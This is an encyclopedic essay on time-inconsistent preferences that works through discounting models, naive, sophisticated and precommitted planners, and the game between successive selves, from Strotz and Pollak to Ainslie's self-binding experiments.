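# Time-inconsistent preferences and the problem of aligning a present agent with its future selves

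## What time-inconsistent preferences are

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it will predictably want to abandon the plan it now judges best, even if it learns nothing new in the meantime. For example, a person plans to start saving for retirement next month but, whenever next month comes, would rather spend the money and start the month after. Economists have worked on the problem since Strotz asked, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), whether someone free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it. Philosophers study it as a difficulty about rational choice over time. Some researchers on artificial agents study it too, because a machine that plans ahead also depends on its later choices to carry out the plan.

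*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) illustrates time-inconsistent preferences with an agent that knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units of benefit that same day and 30 units on Wednesday. The agent multiplies any benefit t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

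Nothing happened overnight except that a day passed. Seen from Monday, a unit on Wednesday counts for two-thirds as much as a unit on Tuesday (1/3 against 1/2); seen from Tuesday, it counts for half as much. Waiting pays only if that ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53, and the ratio drops through this mark between one day and the next. (Miller and Yampolskiy state the case in money. It is safer to read the numbers as benefit, because someone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will compare sums of money at that rate, however impatient they are.)

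### Three ways of weighting the future

The rule 1/(1+t) is a discount function, which weights a benefit by how far off it is. It belongs to the hyperbolic family, 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 1, moving a benefit from today to tomorrow halves its weight, and moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its weight by about 3 per cent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) opens with an observation that fits this shape: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

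Exponential discounting weights a benefit t days away by δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1, so each further day of delay shrinks the benefit by the same factor. With the payoffs above, the agent on Monday compares 16δ with 30δ². Dividing both by δ leaves 16 against 30δ, which is the comparison it will make on Tuesday. The agent waits if δ is above 8/15 and takes the 16 if δ is below 8/15. Even if it is extremely impatient, it has the same preference on both days.

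The present-biased or β–δ model is a compromise between the two. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, trace it to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and by Laibson in 1997. The model keeps the exponential weights but multiplies every future benefit by an extra factor β below 1, giving the weights 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. On Monday both options lie in the future, so β applies to both and does not change their ranking. On Tuesday it applies only to the 30. The agent therefore reverses its preference whenever δ is above 8/15 and βδ is below it.

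| Weighting rule | Monday: 16 on Tuesday | Monday: 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 now | Tuesday: 30 on Wednesday | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 14.4 | 24.3 | 16 | 27 | No |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Present-biased, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 15 | Yes |

Three of these four agents have identical values on Tuesday and differ only in the views they held on Monday, so we can learn little about an agent from a single choice.

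Lattimore and Hutter offer one rationale for exponential weights, which is that an agent would discount this way if it faced the same chance of dying in every period and did not care what happened after its death. Historically, the reason for using exponential weights was mostly convenience. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937, and Miller and Yampolskiy quote him stressing the "arbitrariness" of his assumptions.

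Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only rule based solely on distance in time that avoids reversals, but a rule can also depend on the date itself. He gives the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September, which he may give a certain weight because that day is his birthday. Unlike a weight based on how many weeks away the date is, this one stays the same as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter showed more generally that preferences are time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses on any later day are proportional to those it gave the same dates on the first day. Suppose an agent permanently fixes Tuesday's weight at 1/2 and Wednesday's at 1/3. A reward of 16 on Tuesday is then worth 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, so the agent plans to wait, and on Tuesday it still does. Reversals come from recalculating the weights as dates get closer, so even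 a steep preference for the near future causes none if the weights stay fixed.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that are conflated in the Monday-and-Tuesday story. Preferences are stationary if, on any one day, delaying two benefits equally never changes their ranking. They are time-invariant if the agent applies the same rule every day, counting from that day. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks the same two dated benefits the same way every day. Any two of these properties imply the third. The 1/(1+t) agent is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time-consistent. The agent with weights tied to the calendar is time-consistent even though it is neither stationary nor time-invariant. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day on Monday and 0.5 a day on Tuesday is stationary on each day but still reverses its ranking.

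This matters because many experiments ask people on a single day about near and distant choices, and infer that those whose answers differ would go back on their plans. Halevy had first-year students choose between payments a week apart, with the earlier payment either immediate or four weeks away, and asked them again four weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent students also had stationary preferences. Switching between the near and distant choices on the first day therefore poorly predicted who would later change their mind, though the stakes were small ($10 or $100) and a student short of cash in a given week may look inconsistent for that reason alone.

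Preferences can also be time-inconsistent for reasons other than discounting. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) lists criteria that penalise variance and rules that distort probabilities, and *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) treats cases in which the agent's present situation, such as its current wealth, affects what it is trying to maximise. Suppose an investor wants high expected wealth and low variance. On Monday, the variance includes the spread between a good Tuesday and a bad one. By Tuesday that uncertainty has been resolved, so the investor weighs only the remaining risk and may reject the portfolio that Monday's plan prescribed for this situation.

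### Four things that look alike

If the agent says on Monday that it will wait but takes the 16 on Tuesday, the weighting rule is one possible explanation. There are at least three others, and they call for different responses.

The agent's ultimate values may have changed. Perhaps the 30 was a gift to a cause, and by Tuesday the agent no longer cares about the cause. We can distinguish this from the effect of distance by offering both benefits on the same day. Offered 16 now or 30 now, the hyperbolic agent takes the 30 on any day, while the agent whose values have changed doesn't want the 30 however near or far it is. If the agent could foresee the change, its preferences are still time-inconsistent in the broad sense, since today's best plan will predictably not be tomorrow's, but the inconsistency comes from a change in what it wants rather than from the reward being closer.

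Or the agent may have learned something, such as that the person who promised the 30 is about to go bankrupt. Had the agent known this on Monday, it would have agreed to drop its plan then. Such a case is hard to tell apart from a true reversal, as *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows with a well-known 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth did so when the experimenters let them revise the choice on the day. Many researchers read that as a clear example of a reversal.

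Strack and Taubinsky show how perfectly time-consistent people could produce the same shift towards unhealthy snacks. In their example, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units, and an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy one by 1 unit. A week ahead, when people don't yet know how they will feel, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so they all order it. On the day, 80 per cent of them learn that they don't feel gorged and switch to the unhealthy snack.

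The general result is stronger than the example. When options lie along a single scale and preferences peak at one point on it, choices rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair always reverses the earlier one, which almost never happens in data. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky add that an experimenter can still identify time inconsistency if people can put a price on the alternatives, for instance in money whose value to them stays the same between the two dates. The result means that a lopsided pattern of changed plans is weak evidence of time inconsistency, though it doesn't show that people are time-consistent.

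Weakness of will, finally, is acting against one's own present judgement. A weak-willed agent would think on Tuesday that waiting for the 30 was better overall, and take the 16 anyway. The hyperbolic agent takes the 16 because on Tuesday it thinks the 16 is better, though it thought otherwise on Monday. People who break a diet probably do some of each.

### Successive selves

Writers often describe the disagreement as one between selves. A self is the agent at one moment, with the preferences it has then, so the example has a Monday self and a Tuesday self. The ungrammatical title of He and Zhou's survey, in which "I" is plural, comes from this usage. Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and economists since then have applied the tools they use for groups, treating the selves as players in a game who move one after another.

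Talking about present and future selves does not imply that a person is literally several people, or that the selves have different underlying tastes. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who, every day, would take $100 now over $105 tomorrow, and $105 in eleven days over $100 in ten. This person's basic preferences never change. Yet the self on day 10 prefers the $100, which is now immediate, while the self ten days earlier preferred the $105 a day later. Each self may also be rational in the economic sense of having complete and transitive preferences and acting on them. Whether the sequence of selves is rational as a whole is a separate question, and the post is "not entirely convinced" that disagreement among them amounts to a failure.

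This behavior can even be modeled without multiple selves. Chatterjee and Garrett model a single agent whose patience varies at random. Each day it draws a new discount factor, and it plans in advance for every possible draw. Suppose the factor is either 0.9 or 0.5. If Tuesday's draw is 0.5, the 30 on Wednesday is worth 15 on Tuesday, less than the 16, and the agent already agrees on Monday that it should take the 16 if this happens. If it was too confident of drawing 0.9, it made a bad forecast, but its preferences don't conflict. In the extreme case where the agent feels certain of being patient and never is, its preferences and beliefs match those of a present-biased agent that doesn't foresee its bias.

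The choice between these descriptions can change the conclusion. The economists Heidhues and Kőszegi judged credit contracts by the standard of a long-run self without present bias and concluded that people borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett, who treat the person as a single self, find that people often consume too late instead.

### Four kinds of agent

An agent can deal with time-inconsistent preferences in several ways, and adding one more option shows how these ways differ. Suppose that on Monday the agent can take 9 units immediately instead of facing Tuesday's choice.

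A naive agent plans as if its future selves will share its present preferences. On Monday it turns down the 9 because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, which it had valued at only 8 on Monday.

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its future selves' preferences and chooses the best plan they will carry out. It foresees that Tuesday will bring the 16, so it accepts the 9.

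A precommitted agent acts now to remove or penalise the options that a later self would otherwise take. On Monday it arranges for the 16 to be cancelled, and on Wednesday it collects the 30. Cancelling the 16 is worth up to 1 unit to the agent on Monday if the 9 is on offer, and up to 2 units if it is not.

A resolute agent follows its earlier plan without outside constraint, because it adopted that plan, even though its present preferences alone favour another act. It refuses the 9, passes up the 16 on Tuesday although it then prefers the 16 to the 30, and so gets the 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) names Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as philosophers who have defended resoluteness as rational. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one.

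A naive agent can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards at the present step and the next. It can stop at any step to collect a reward, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. At every step it prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and receives nothing. Nonetheless, He and Zhou doubt that the naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents can be ranked, because there is no agreed standard for comparing them: the agent's selves at different times would score them differently.

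This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how a present self can get its later selves to act on its values. It might use penalties, promises, forecasts or resolve, and an agent that can rewrite its own goals or build a successor has further options. The second is whether the present self ought to do this. On Tuesday the agent really does rank the 16 above the 30, and we still need a reason to give Monday's ranking more weight.

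## 1955–1980: Strotz's problem and the game between successive selves

Robert Strotz published his paper in the 1955–56 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*, with an epigraph from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up. In his model, a person has a fixed stock of something to consume by a certain date and must decide how fast to use it up. Strotz left out risk, so nothing the person learns along the way can justify a change of plan.

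At each moment τ the person ranks whole plans. A date t contributes the satisfaction u from consumption on that date, multiplied by a weight λ that depends only on how far off the date is:

value at τ of a plan C = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt, with λ(0) = 1

Anything special about the date itself goes into u. As time passes, u stays as it was and λ slides forward with the person.

A three-day example shows how the plan changes as the weights move with the present. Suppose a person has 110 units to consume, the weights are hyperbolic (1, 1/2 and 1/3), and each day's satisfaction is the logarithm of the amount consumed. An extra unit on a day when the person consumes C then adds about 1/C to that day's satisfaction, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. On day one, that plan is 60, 30 and 20 units. On day two, 50 units remain and the weights on the remaining days are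 1 and 1/2, so the best plan becomes 33.3 and 16.7. The last day gets a sixth less than the person originally planned.

### Why only exponential weights leave the plan alone

Strotz's proof uses the calculus of variations, but a comparison of ratios gives the same result. On day zero the best plan equalises λ(t) × u′(C(t)) across dates, where u′ is the satisfaction from one more unit. If it didn't, the person could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. For any two dates s and t, therefore,

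u′(C(s)) / u′(C(t)) = λ(t) / λ(s).

When the person re-examines the plan at a later moment τ, the same reasoning applies with the shifted weights:

u′(C(s)) / u′(C(t)) = λ(t − τ) / λ(s − τ).

The person keeps the old plan only if the two right-hand sides agree for every s, t and τ. Now let s be the moment of re-examination itself. Since λ(0) = 1, the condition becomes

λ(t) = λ(τ) × λ(t − τ).

For the best plan to stay best as time passes, the weight on a two-day delay must be the square of the one-day weight, the weight on a three-day delay its cube, and in general λ(t) = k^t with k = λ(1). Hyperbolic weights fail this condition because the one-day weight is 1/2, whose square is 1/4, but the two-day weight is 1/3. Conversely, if the weights are k^t, moving forward by τ multiplies them all by the same number, so the best plan doesn't change. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no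 reason to expect people to start out with such weights.

Strotz allowed weights of any shape but made every self use the same ones, shifted. Lattimore and Hutter gave each self its own list of weights, which is how they reached their more general condition that the lists be proportional. The proof that nothing looser will do is short. Offer the agent a reward on one of two future dates, with the sizes chosen so that the first self is exactly indifferent. If a later self trades off the two dates at any other ratio, it strictly prefers one reward, and making that reward very slightly smaller turns the first self against it without changing the later self's mind. (The continuous-time version of the condition is older. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits it to a 1976 paper by Burness.)

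Real weights will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, if only because computers round their numbers, so Lattimore and Hutter also bounded the damage. They define regret by the first self's weights, as the value of its own plan carried out in full minus the value of what a naive agent ends up doing. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights of selves j and k, added up over the dates still ahead of both, and let t be a date by which the first self has at most ε left to gain. Then

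regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t).

Small rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off exponential weights at a sufficiently distant horizon. But the differences between neighbouring selves add up, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the loss comes close to the bound. Each self puts a weight δ on every later date up to some end date, and none on the present. The first self plans to start collecting rewards of just under 1 the next day and to continue to the end. The next self puts no weight on that day's reward and finds it slightly better to start one day later. Every later self reasons the same way until time runs out, and the agent collects a single reward instead of a long run of them.

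With 100 days and a difference of only δ = 0.01 between neighbouring selves, the first self loses almost everything it planned for. The bound is reassuring only when the sum of the differences is small compared with what the first self has at stake.

### Spendthrifts, precommitters and consistent planners

A person whose discount weights aren't exponential may never notice the problem. Strotz called this naive agent a spendthrift, who makes a new plan each day and carries out only the beginning of it. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973) complained in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* that such behaviour, in retrospect, "makes no sense from any point of view".

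Someone who notices the inconsistency can precommit, and Strotz found many examples in ordinary life. People join savings clubs that pay poor interest. He had his own salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although he "could use the interest". He thought joining the army was perhaps the supreme device open to most people, unless marriage was. Buying on credit also binds the buyer, so precommitment need not be prudent. Debt can pay for a pleasure now and leave less money for every later date, whereas a contract to save a fixed sum each month divides money among later dates while they are still distant and the person weighs them more evenly.

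Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also pay to keep their options open. This is plausible, but his model doesn't include uncertainty, and he had no evidence on how the desire to keep options open compares in strength with the desire to bind oneself.

A person who can't precommit can plan as the sophisticated agent does, which Strotz called consistent planning. He supposed that most people are born with discount weights that overvalue the near future, that their upbringing teaches them to act on exponential weights instead, and that they binge when the inborn weights prevail. His evidence was thin. He attributed the pay-day sprees of poorer Americans to a lack of such training, but he measured nobody's weights, and the sociologists he cited for the facts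 blamed anxiety over low and irregular incomes.

### Pollak's correction

Strotz also gave an incorrect formula for the consistent plan. He argued that the planner should replace the true weights with the exponential curve that has the same slope at zero delay, and then maximise as usual. For weights of 1/(1 + t), with t in days, that slope is −1 and the substitute is e^(−t), which falls much faster at longer delays. If a stock had to last ten days and satisfaction were logarithmic in consumption, Strotz's planner would use 63 per cent of the stock on the first day.

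The problem with Strotz's derivation is that each self can only rearrange consumption within the very short span of time it controls. The total for that span is fixed, so no self ever weighs consuming a unit itself against leaving it to its successors. As the span shrinks to zero, the only feature of the discount weights that still matters is how steeply they fall at that instant.

Robert Pollak corrected this in 1968, using a method that Encarnacion sets out in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak assumed that the person reconsiders at a finite number of moments. He began with the last moment and worked out what the person would do with every possible remaining stock. He then moved back one moment and found the best plan that the last self would follow, and so on back to the start. Finally, he let the number of decision moments grow without limit. With logarithmic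 satisfaction, the resulting path is the spendthrift's, which in the ten-day case uses up about 35 per cent of the stock on the first day.

The three-day example shows why. The day-two self will consume two-thirds of whatever it inherits, but the day-one self would prefer it to consume three-fifths. With logarithmic utility, the day-one self's loss from this disagreement is the same however much it leaves, so the loss doesn't affect how much it chooses to leave. It consumes 60 units whether or not it foresees the disagreement. The sophisticated and naive agents therefore spend the same amount each day, though only the naive one is surprised on day two. Strotz had called the consistent planner "thrifty", but in this case it saves no more than the naive agent.

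An observer who saw only the spending couldn't tell these two agents apart, or tell either of them from a person with stable preferences. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* cites Donaldson and Selden (1981), who showed that for preferences of this kind a single unchanging utility function would produce the same behaviour. In the example, a person with fixed weights in the proportions 18 : 10 : 5 would plan 60, 33.3 and 16.7 on day one and never revise the plan. The behaviour therefore makes sense from a point of view that none of the selves ever held, so the complaint by Blackorby and colleagues doesn't hold here.

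Strotz apparently accepted Pollak's criticism. Encarnacion agreed that the slope rule was wrong but objected that Pollak's method assumes a kind of precommitment, since each self chooses as though later choices were restricted to certain continuations. This objection seems to mistake a forecast for a constraint, because the earlier selves only predict what the later ones will freely choose. Encarnacion preferred to keep Strotz's idea of substitute weights and to choose the exponential curve that gives the present the same share of the total weight as the true curve does. But the later selves still have their true weights, which give them a reason to depart from the plan. They would keep to it only if the agent had been trained as Strotz described or were resolute.

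### The game between selves

Pollak's procedure solves the game between selves by working backward from the last move to the first, a method game theorists call backward induction. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It specifies a choice for every self in every situation that could arise, and no self would do better in any of them by changing only its own choice. When the players are the selves of one agent, economists call this an intrapersonal equilibrium.

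Lattimore and Hutter give an example with rewards on three dates. Self 1 gives the dates weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can stop and take a reward of 4 at once, or it can go on and let self 2 choose how to continue. Self 2 gives the second and third dates weights of 3 and 1.

| Path | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 of what lies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
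| Go on, then hold out for the late reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent goes on because it expects to hold out for 9. Self 2 takes the early reward and self 1 ends up with 5. The sophisticated agent starts from self 2's choice, sees that going on leads to 5, and stops at once for 8. An agent that can bind self 2 to hold out gets 9. (The potential addict, whom Peter Hammond discussed in the 1970s, faces a choice with the same structure.)

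Binding is worth only 1 unit to a sophisticated agent, which gives some support to Strotz's remark about uncertainty. Suppose the late reward of 3 falls through with probability p, and the agent has to bind itself before it knows whether this will happen. If the reward fails, the bound agent gets rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which self 1 values at 3. Binding is then worth 9 − 6p on average, against 8 for stopping, so it is the worse choice once p exceeds one in six. The naive agent wouldn't give up anything to be bound, since it expects to hold out anyway.

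Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent cannot in general be described as an ordinary maximiser with a different set of weights, which is how Strotz had described the consistent planner. In the example, if the tempting reward on the second date is reduced from 3 to 1, self 2 values taking it at 3 and holding out at 6, so it holds out. The sophisticated self 1 therefore goes on and gets 9, although it refused to go on when the tempting reward was 3. An agent maximising with a single fixed set of weights would have no reason to start going on because a later reward had been reduced. For the same reason, an agent can gain by destroying one of its own options.

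Both selves would also be better off if self 1 went on and self 2 held out than if self 1 stopped. Self 1 would get 9 instead of 8, and self 2 would get 6 instead of nothing. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, compare such equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players end up with an outcome that both like less than another available outcome. Self 2 would promise to hold out if that could persuade self 1 to go on, but once self 1 has gone on, self 2 gets 9 by not holding out and only 6 by keeping the promise.

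Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, model successive generations instead of successive selves. Each generation cares about its descendants but gives extra weight to its own consumption, and it can't dictate what the next one will save. The same mathematics describes one person with present-biased weights. "Second-best" refers to the best a generation can do when its successors will follow their own preferences.

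The three-day stock of 110 units illustrates this problem. In equilibrium the three parties, whether days or generations, consume 60, 33.3 and 16.7. All three would prefer 59, 33.3 and 17.7. The third gets one more unit, the second gives up nothing and is glad the third has more, and the first values the third's extra unit above the one it gives up. But the first can't get this result by saving a unit, because the second will consume 34 of the 51 units left and pass on 17. The first values that outcome slightly less than the equilibrium.

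The algebra is the same whether the players are successive selves or generations, but we may judge the outcome differently. A generation that leaves too little harms other people, while it is less obvious that a person who leaves too little for a later self harms anybody else. Strotz had already moved between the two readings when he compared the selves to a family of brothers.

### Whether the game has a solution

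Pollak assumed that his sequence of solutions converges to a limit. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed that a solution may not exist even with a finite number of decisions. According to Ekeland and Lazrak, this is because a later self's choice can jump when what it inherits changes only slightly.

Suppose a later self will bank its money if it inherits less than 50, will spend everything on a trip if it inherits more, and is indifferent at exactly 50. The earlier self wants to leave as much as it can without paying for the trip. If the later self would travel on exactly 50, then leaving 49 is better than leaving 48, 49.9 is better than 49, and no amount is best. If it would bank exactly 50, the earlier self does best by leaving 50. So whether a solution exists can depend on how an indifferent self breaks a tie, and when there are several earlier selves, the tie-break that suits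 one may not suit another.

Peleg and Yaari proposed a weaker notion of equilibrium than Pollak's, which required each self's choice to be best whatever the earlier selves had done. As He and Zhou describe it, Peleg and Yaari required only that no self could gain by departing from the plan when all the others keep to it, starting from the agent's actual situation. A self's planned choices in circumstances that never arise need not be its best, which allows some odd plans. Suppose, in the version of the three-date game with the smaller temptation, that self 1 stops at once because it expects self 2 to take the early reward. Self 2 would in fact hold out, but it never gets to move, so the plan is still an equilibrium for Peleg and Yaari. Pollak's requirement excludes it, and seems the better account of a self that predicts its successors correctly.

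In *Consistent Plans* (1980), Steven Goldman defended the earlier notion by proving that an equilibrium of Pollak's kind exists under fairly general conditions when the number of decisions is finite. Ekeland and Lazrak later wrote that such games "typically fail" to have one, which is hard to reconcile with Goldman's result. The jumps still make the equilibrium awkward to compute and its existence hard to prove in wider settings.

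Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium exists for agents that have finitely many actions and observations at each step but may live forever, provided that the far future counts for less and less. They set every reward after some date to zero and solved the resulting finite game by backward induction. Then they moved the date further and further into the future. Because each step has finitely many actions, there is some sequence of these solutions in which any given self's choice eventually stops changing. Those final choices form an equilibrium of the endless game.

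### Two equilibria for one agent

The same game may have several equilibria. One example involves an agent that looks only one step ahead and can stop to take a reward that grows with each step (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on). If the agent is naive, it postpones the reward forever. Strotz had noticed similar behavior in the miser, who saves for a planned purchase and continually puts it off. If the agent is sophisticated, there are exactly two equilibria, one in which its rule is to stop at every odd step and one in which its rule is to stop at every even step.

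Both rules are self-consistent for the same reason. A self will wait if it expects the next self to stop, because the next reward is larger and still within its view. It will stop if it expects the next self to wait, because it would otherwise see only zeros ahead. The agent stops at once and collects 1/2 under one rule, and stops at the second step and collects 2/3 under the other.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the rule it prefers, the one that leads to 2/3, because it moves first. But at the second step, the second self moves first in the rest of the game. By the same argument, it could switch rules and expect 3/4, and so could the third self, which would return the agent to postponing forever. The equilibrium holds only if the second self treats the matter as already decided, and its preferences give it no reason to do so.

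A last day would remove the ambiguity. The last self stops, since it has nothing to wait for, so the self before it waits, the one before that stops, and so on back to the first day. The first self therefore waits if the number of days is even and stops if it is odd. An agent with a thousand days ahead of it would change what it does today if it learned there would be one more, although it doesn't care about anything beyond tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter count the lack of a unique answer as another reason to build agents with consistent weights, and they found surprisingly little work on how the selves might settle on one equilibrium.

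All of this assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees its own behaviour. The early papers concentrated on this case because, as Tyson points out, Strotz's treatment of it needed repair. They didn't examine whether people do foresee their own behaviour, but later economists cited them to justify making sophistication the standard assumption.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe one way a naive agent could come to behave like a sophisticated one. The agent faces the same problem repeatedly. After each round it looks at what it actually did at every step, assumes its later selves will do the same next time, and chooses its best response. Over a horizon of T periods, its behaviour matches the sophisticated agent's after at most T − 1 rounds, because each round corrects at least one more step, working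 back from the end.

The growing reward with six days (five periods) takes the full four rounds. The agent begins by waiting until the last day. In response, its first self stops at once in the next round, waits in the round after that, stops again, and finally waits for good, with the second self now stopping. So for most of the process, the agent isn't getting steadily closer to the right first move. Hu and Zhou treat the number of rounds as a measure of how inconsistent the preferences are. The procedure needs a situation that repeats, and people get few chances to learn from decisions such as how to spend their retirement savings.

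### Continuous time

Strotz posed his problem in continuous time, and for decades nobody had an exact definition of equilibrium for that setting. In an equilibrium, no self can gain by departing from the plan. But in continuous time each self acts only for an instant, which has no length, so one self's departure has no effect on the outcome and every plan passes this test.

Ekeland and Lazrak dealt with this by letting each self control a short span of length ε while all later selves follow the proposed rule. They calculated the self's gain from acting differently during the span, divided it by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. The rule is an equilibrium if no departure has a positive rate of gain. Unlike Strotz's planner, each self chooses how much to consume in its span and therefore how much to leave for later selves. Ekeland and Lazrak also found that the naive path is an equilibrium only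 when satisfaction is logarithmic, which fits Pollak's special case. Other researchers have extended the definition to random environments, including ones with investors who dislike variance.

According to He and Zhou, a rule can satisfy the definition even if the agent would gain by departing from it for every span, however short. If departing for a span of length ε gains the agent ε², for example, the rate of gain goes to zero with ε, so the rule passes. In 2019 two groups proposed a stricter definition, strong equilibrium, under which a departure must bring no gain once the span is short enough. One of them, He and Jiang, then showed that several standard investment and consumption problems have no strong equilibrium, and suggested a requirement of intermediate strength.

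As of He and Zhou's 2021 survey, there were few general proofs that an equilibrium exists. Most assume that the agent's choices don't affect how much randomness it faces, which is awkward for an investor, whose main decision is how much risk to take. Several authors have also proved under this assumption that the equilibrium is unique, but in other models it often isn't. In Ekeland and Lazrak's model of economic growth, a range of long-run levels of capital is compatible with equilibrium, and the range narrows to a single level as the weights approach exponential ones.

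## 1974–1993: Self-binding, bargaining with oneself and resolute choice

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict deciding whether to try a drug. This person would most like to try it and then stop, would next prefer to abstain, and would least like to try it and continue. Once they have tried it, however, they will prefer to continue.

A naive chooser tries the drug, expecting to stop, and ends up addicted, the outcome it originally liked least. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, sees that trying leads to addiction, and abstains. A resolute chooser tries the drug and stops.

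A clinic that let people try the drug once and then locked it away would give the potential addict the same result as keeping a resolution to stop after one try. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers in several fields studied both methods, and whether successive selves could instead strike something like a bargain.

### Binding oneself

The philosopher Jon Elster argued that someone who foresees a change of preference should prepare for it as they would for a fit of weakness, by changing what they will later be able to do. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) sets out Elster's conditions for such binding. It must remove some, but not all, of the agent's later options and add no new ones. It must also take less effort and sacrifice than resisting later without it. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call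 him in. Taking another street adds a few minutes to his trip, while walking past his friends would be hard, so the detour meets both conditions.

Penalties fit this definition awkwardly. Someone who has agreed to pay a friend $500 for every cigarette can still smoke, so we have to say that the option they gave up was smoking for free. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster later wrote more broadly of discarding options, delaying rewards and imposing costs on oneself. He had regarded constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but by the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he thought it closer to the truth that people in politics try to bind others, as Ulysses also did when he put wax in his rowers' ears.

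The psychiatrist George Ainslie sorted these devices by what they act on. *Commitment Passage* (Ainslie 1992), an excerpt from his book *Picoeconomics*, begins with outside constraints, such as wiring one's jaws shut or leaving money with a friend who will give it away if one overeats. He cites Alfred Marshall's observation that people who can't keep alcohol in the house without drinking it pay the retailer a high price to store it and serve it a little at a time. Such constraints may work only as long as they are enforced, since contracts with fines reduced smoking only while they were in force.

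People can also steer their attention away from a temptation, though someone who refuses to think about a subject may miss things they need to know. Or they can control their emotions, for example by checking anger early, before it starts to reinforce itself. But a person who habitually suppresses an emotion may also lose the pleasures that depend on it.

One device Ainslie describes is an alliance between a long-range interest and a very short-range one. Suppose a man wants to stand up to someone who bullies him, but whenever he gets the chance, he prefers to avoid the embarrassment. He normally avoids getting drunk for the same reason. Ainslie gives drinking, avoiding embarrassment and ending the bullying the relative sizes 8, 70 and 100. The 8 alone is never worth more to the man than the 70. But if drinking also gives him the courage to confront the bully, he can add the 8 to the discounted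 value of the 100, and for a while the sum is larger than the 70.

Animals can learn to bind themselves too. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons repeatedly chose between a small amount of food immediately and a larger amount a few seconds later, and they almost always took the small amount. When Ainslie let them make the small reward unavailable several seconds before each choice, some learned to do so regularly. They didn't make the response that did this when it had been changed to have no effect, or when they could make it only just before the choice, when the small reward presumably already looked better. Deluty and colleagues later found that rats will commit themselves to a small early shock to avoid a larger later one, and do so more often the further off the early shock is.

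An exponential discounter would have no use for such a device. Hyperbolic discounting explains why the birds bound themselves early and not late. The experiment also shows that an agent can behave like a sophisticated planner without any theory of its future selves, as long as the same situation recurs.

The evidence on people was less direct. Ainslie and Haendel reported in 1983 that most of the people they asked preferred a $100 cheque they could cash at once to a $200 cheque they could cash in two years, but did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Those answers fit hyperbolic weights. But the respondents gave both answers on a single occasion, and among Halevy's students such answers were a poor predictor of who later changed their mind.

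### Which self an outsider should obey

Ulysses needed his crew to keep him tied up even when he ordered them to let him go. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The economist Thomas Schelling had spent much of two lectures, published as *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), on this question.

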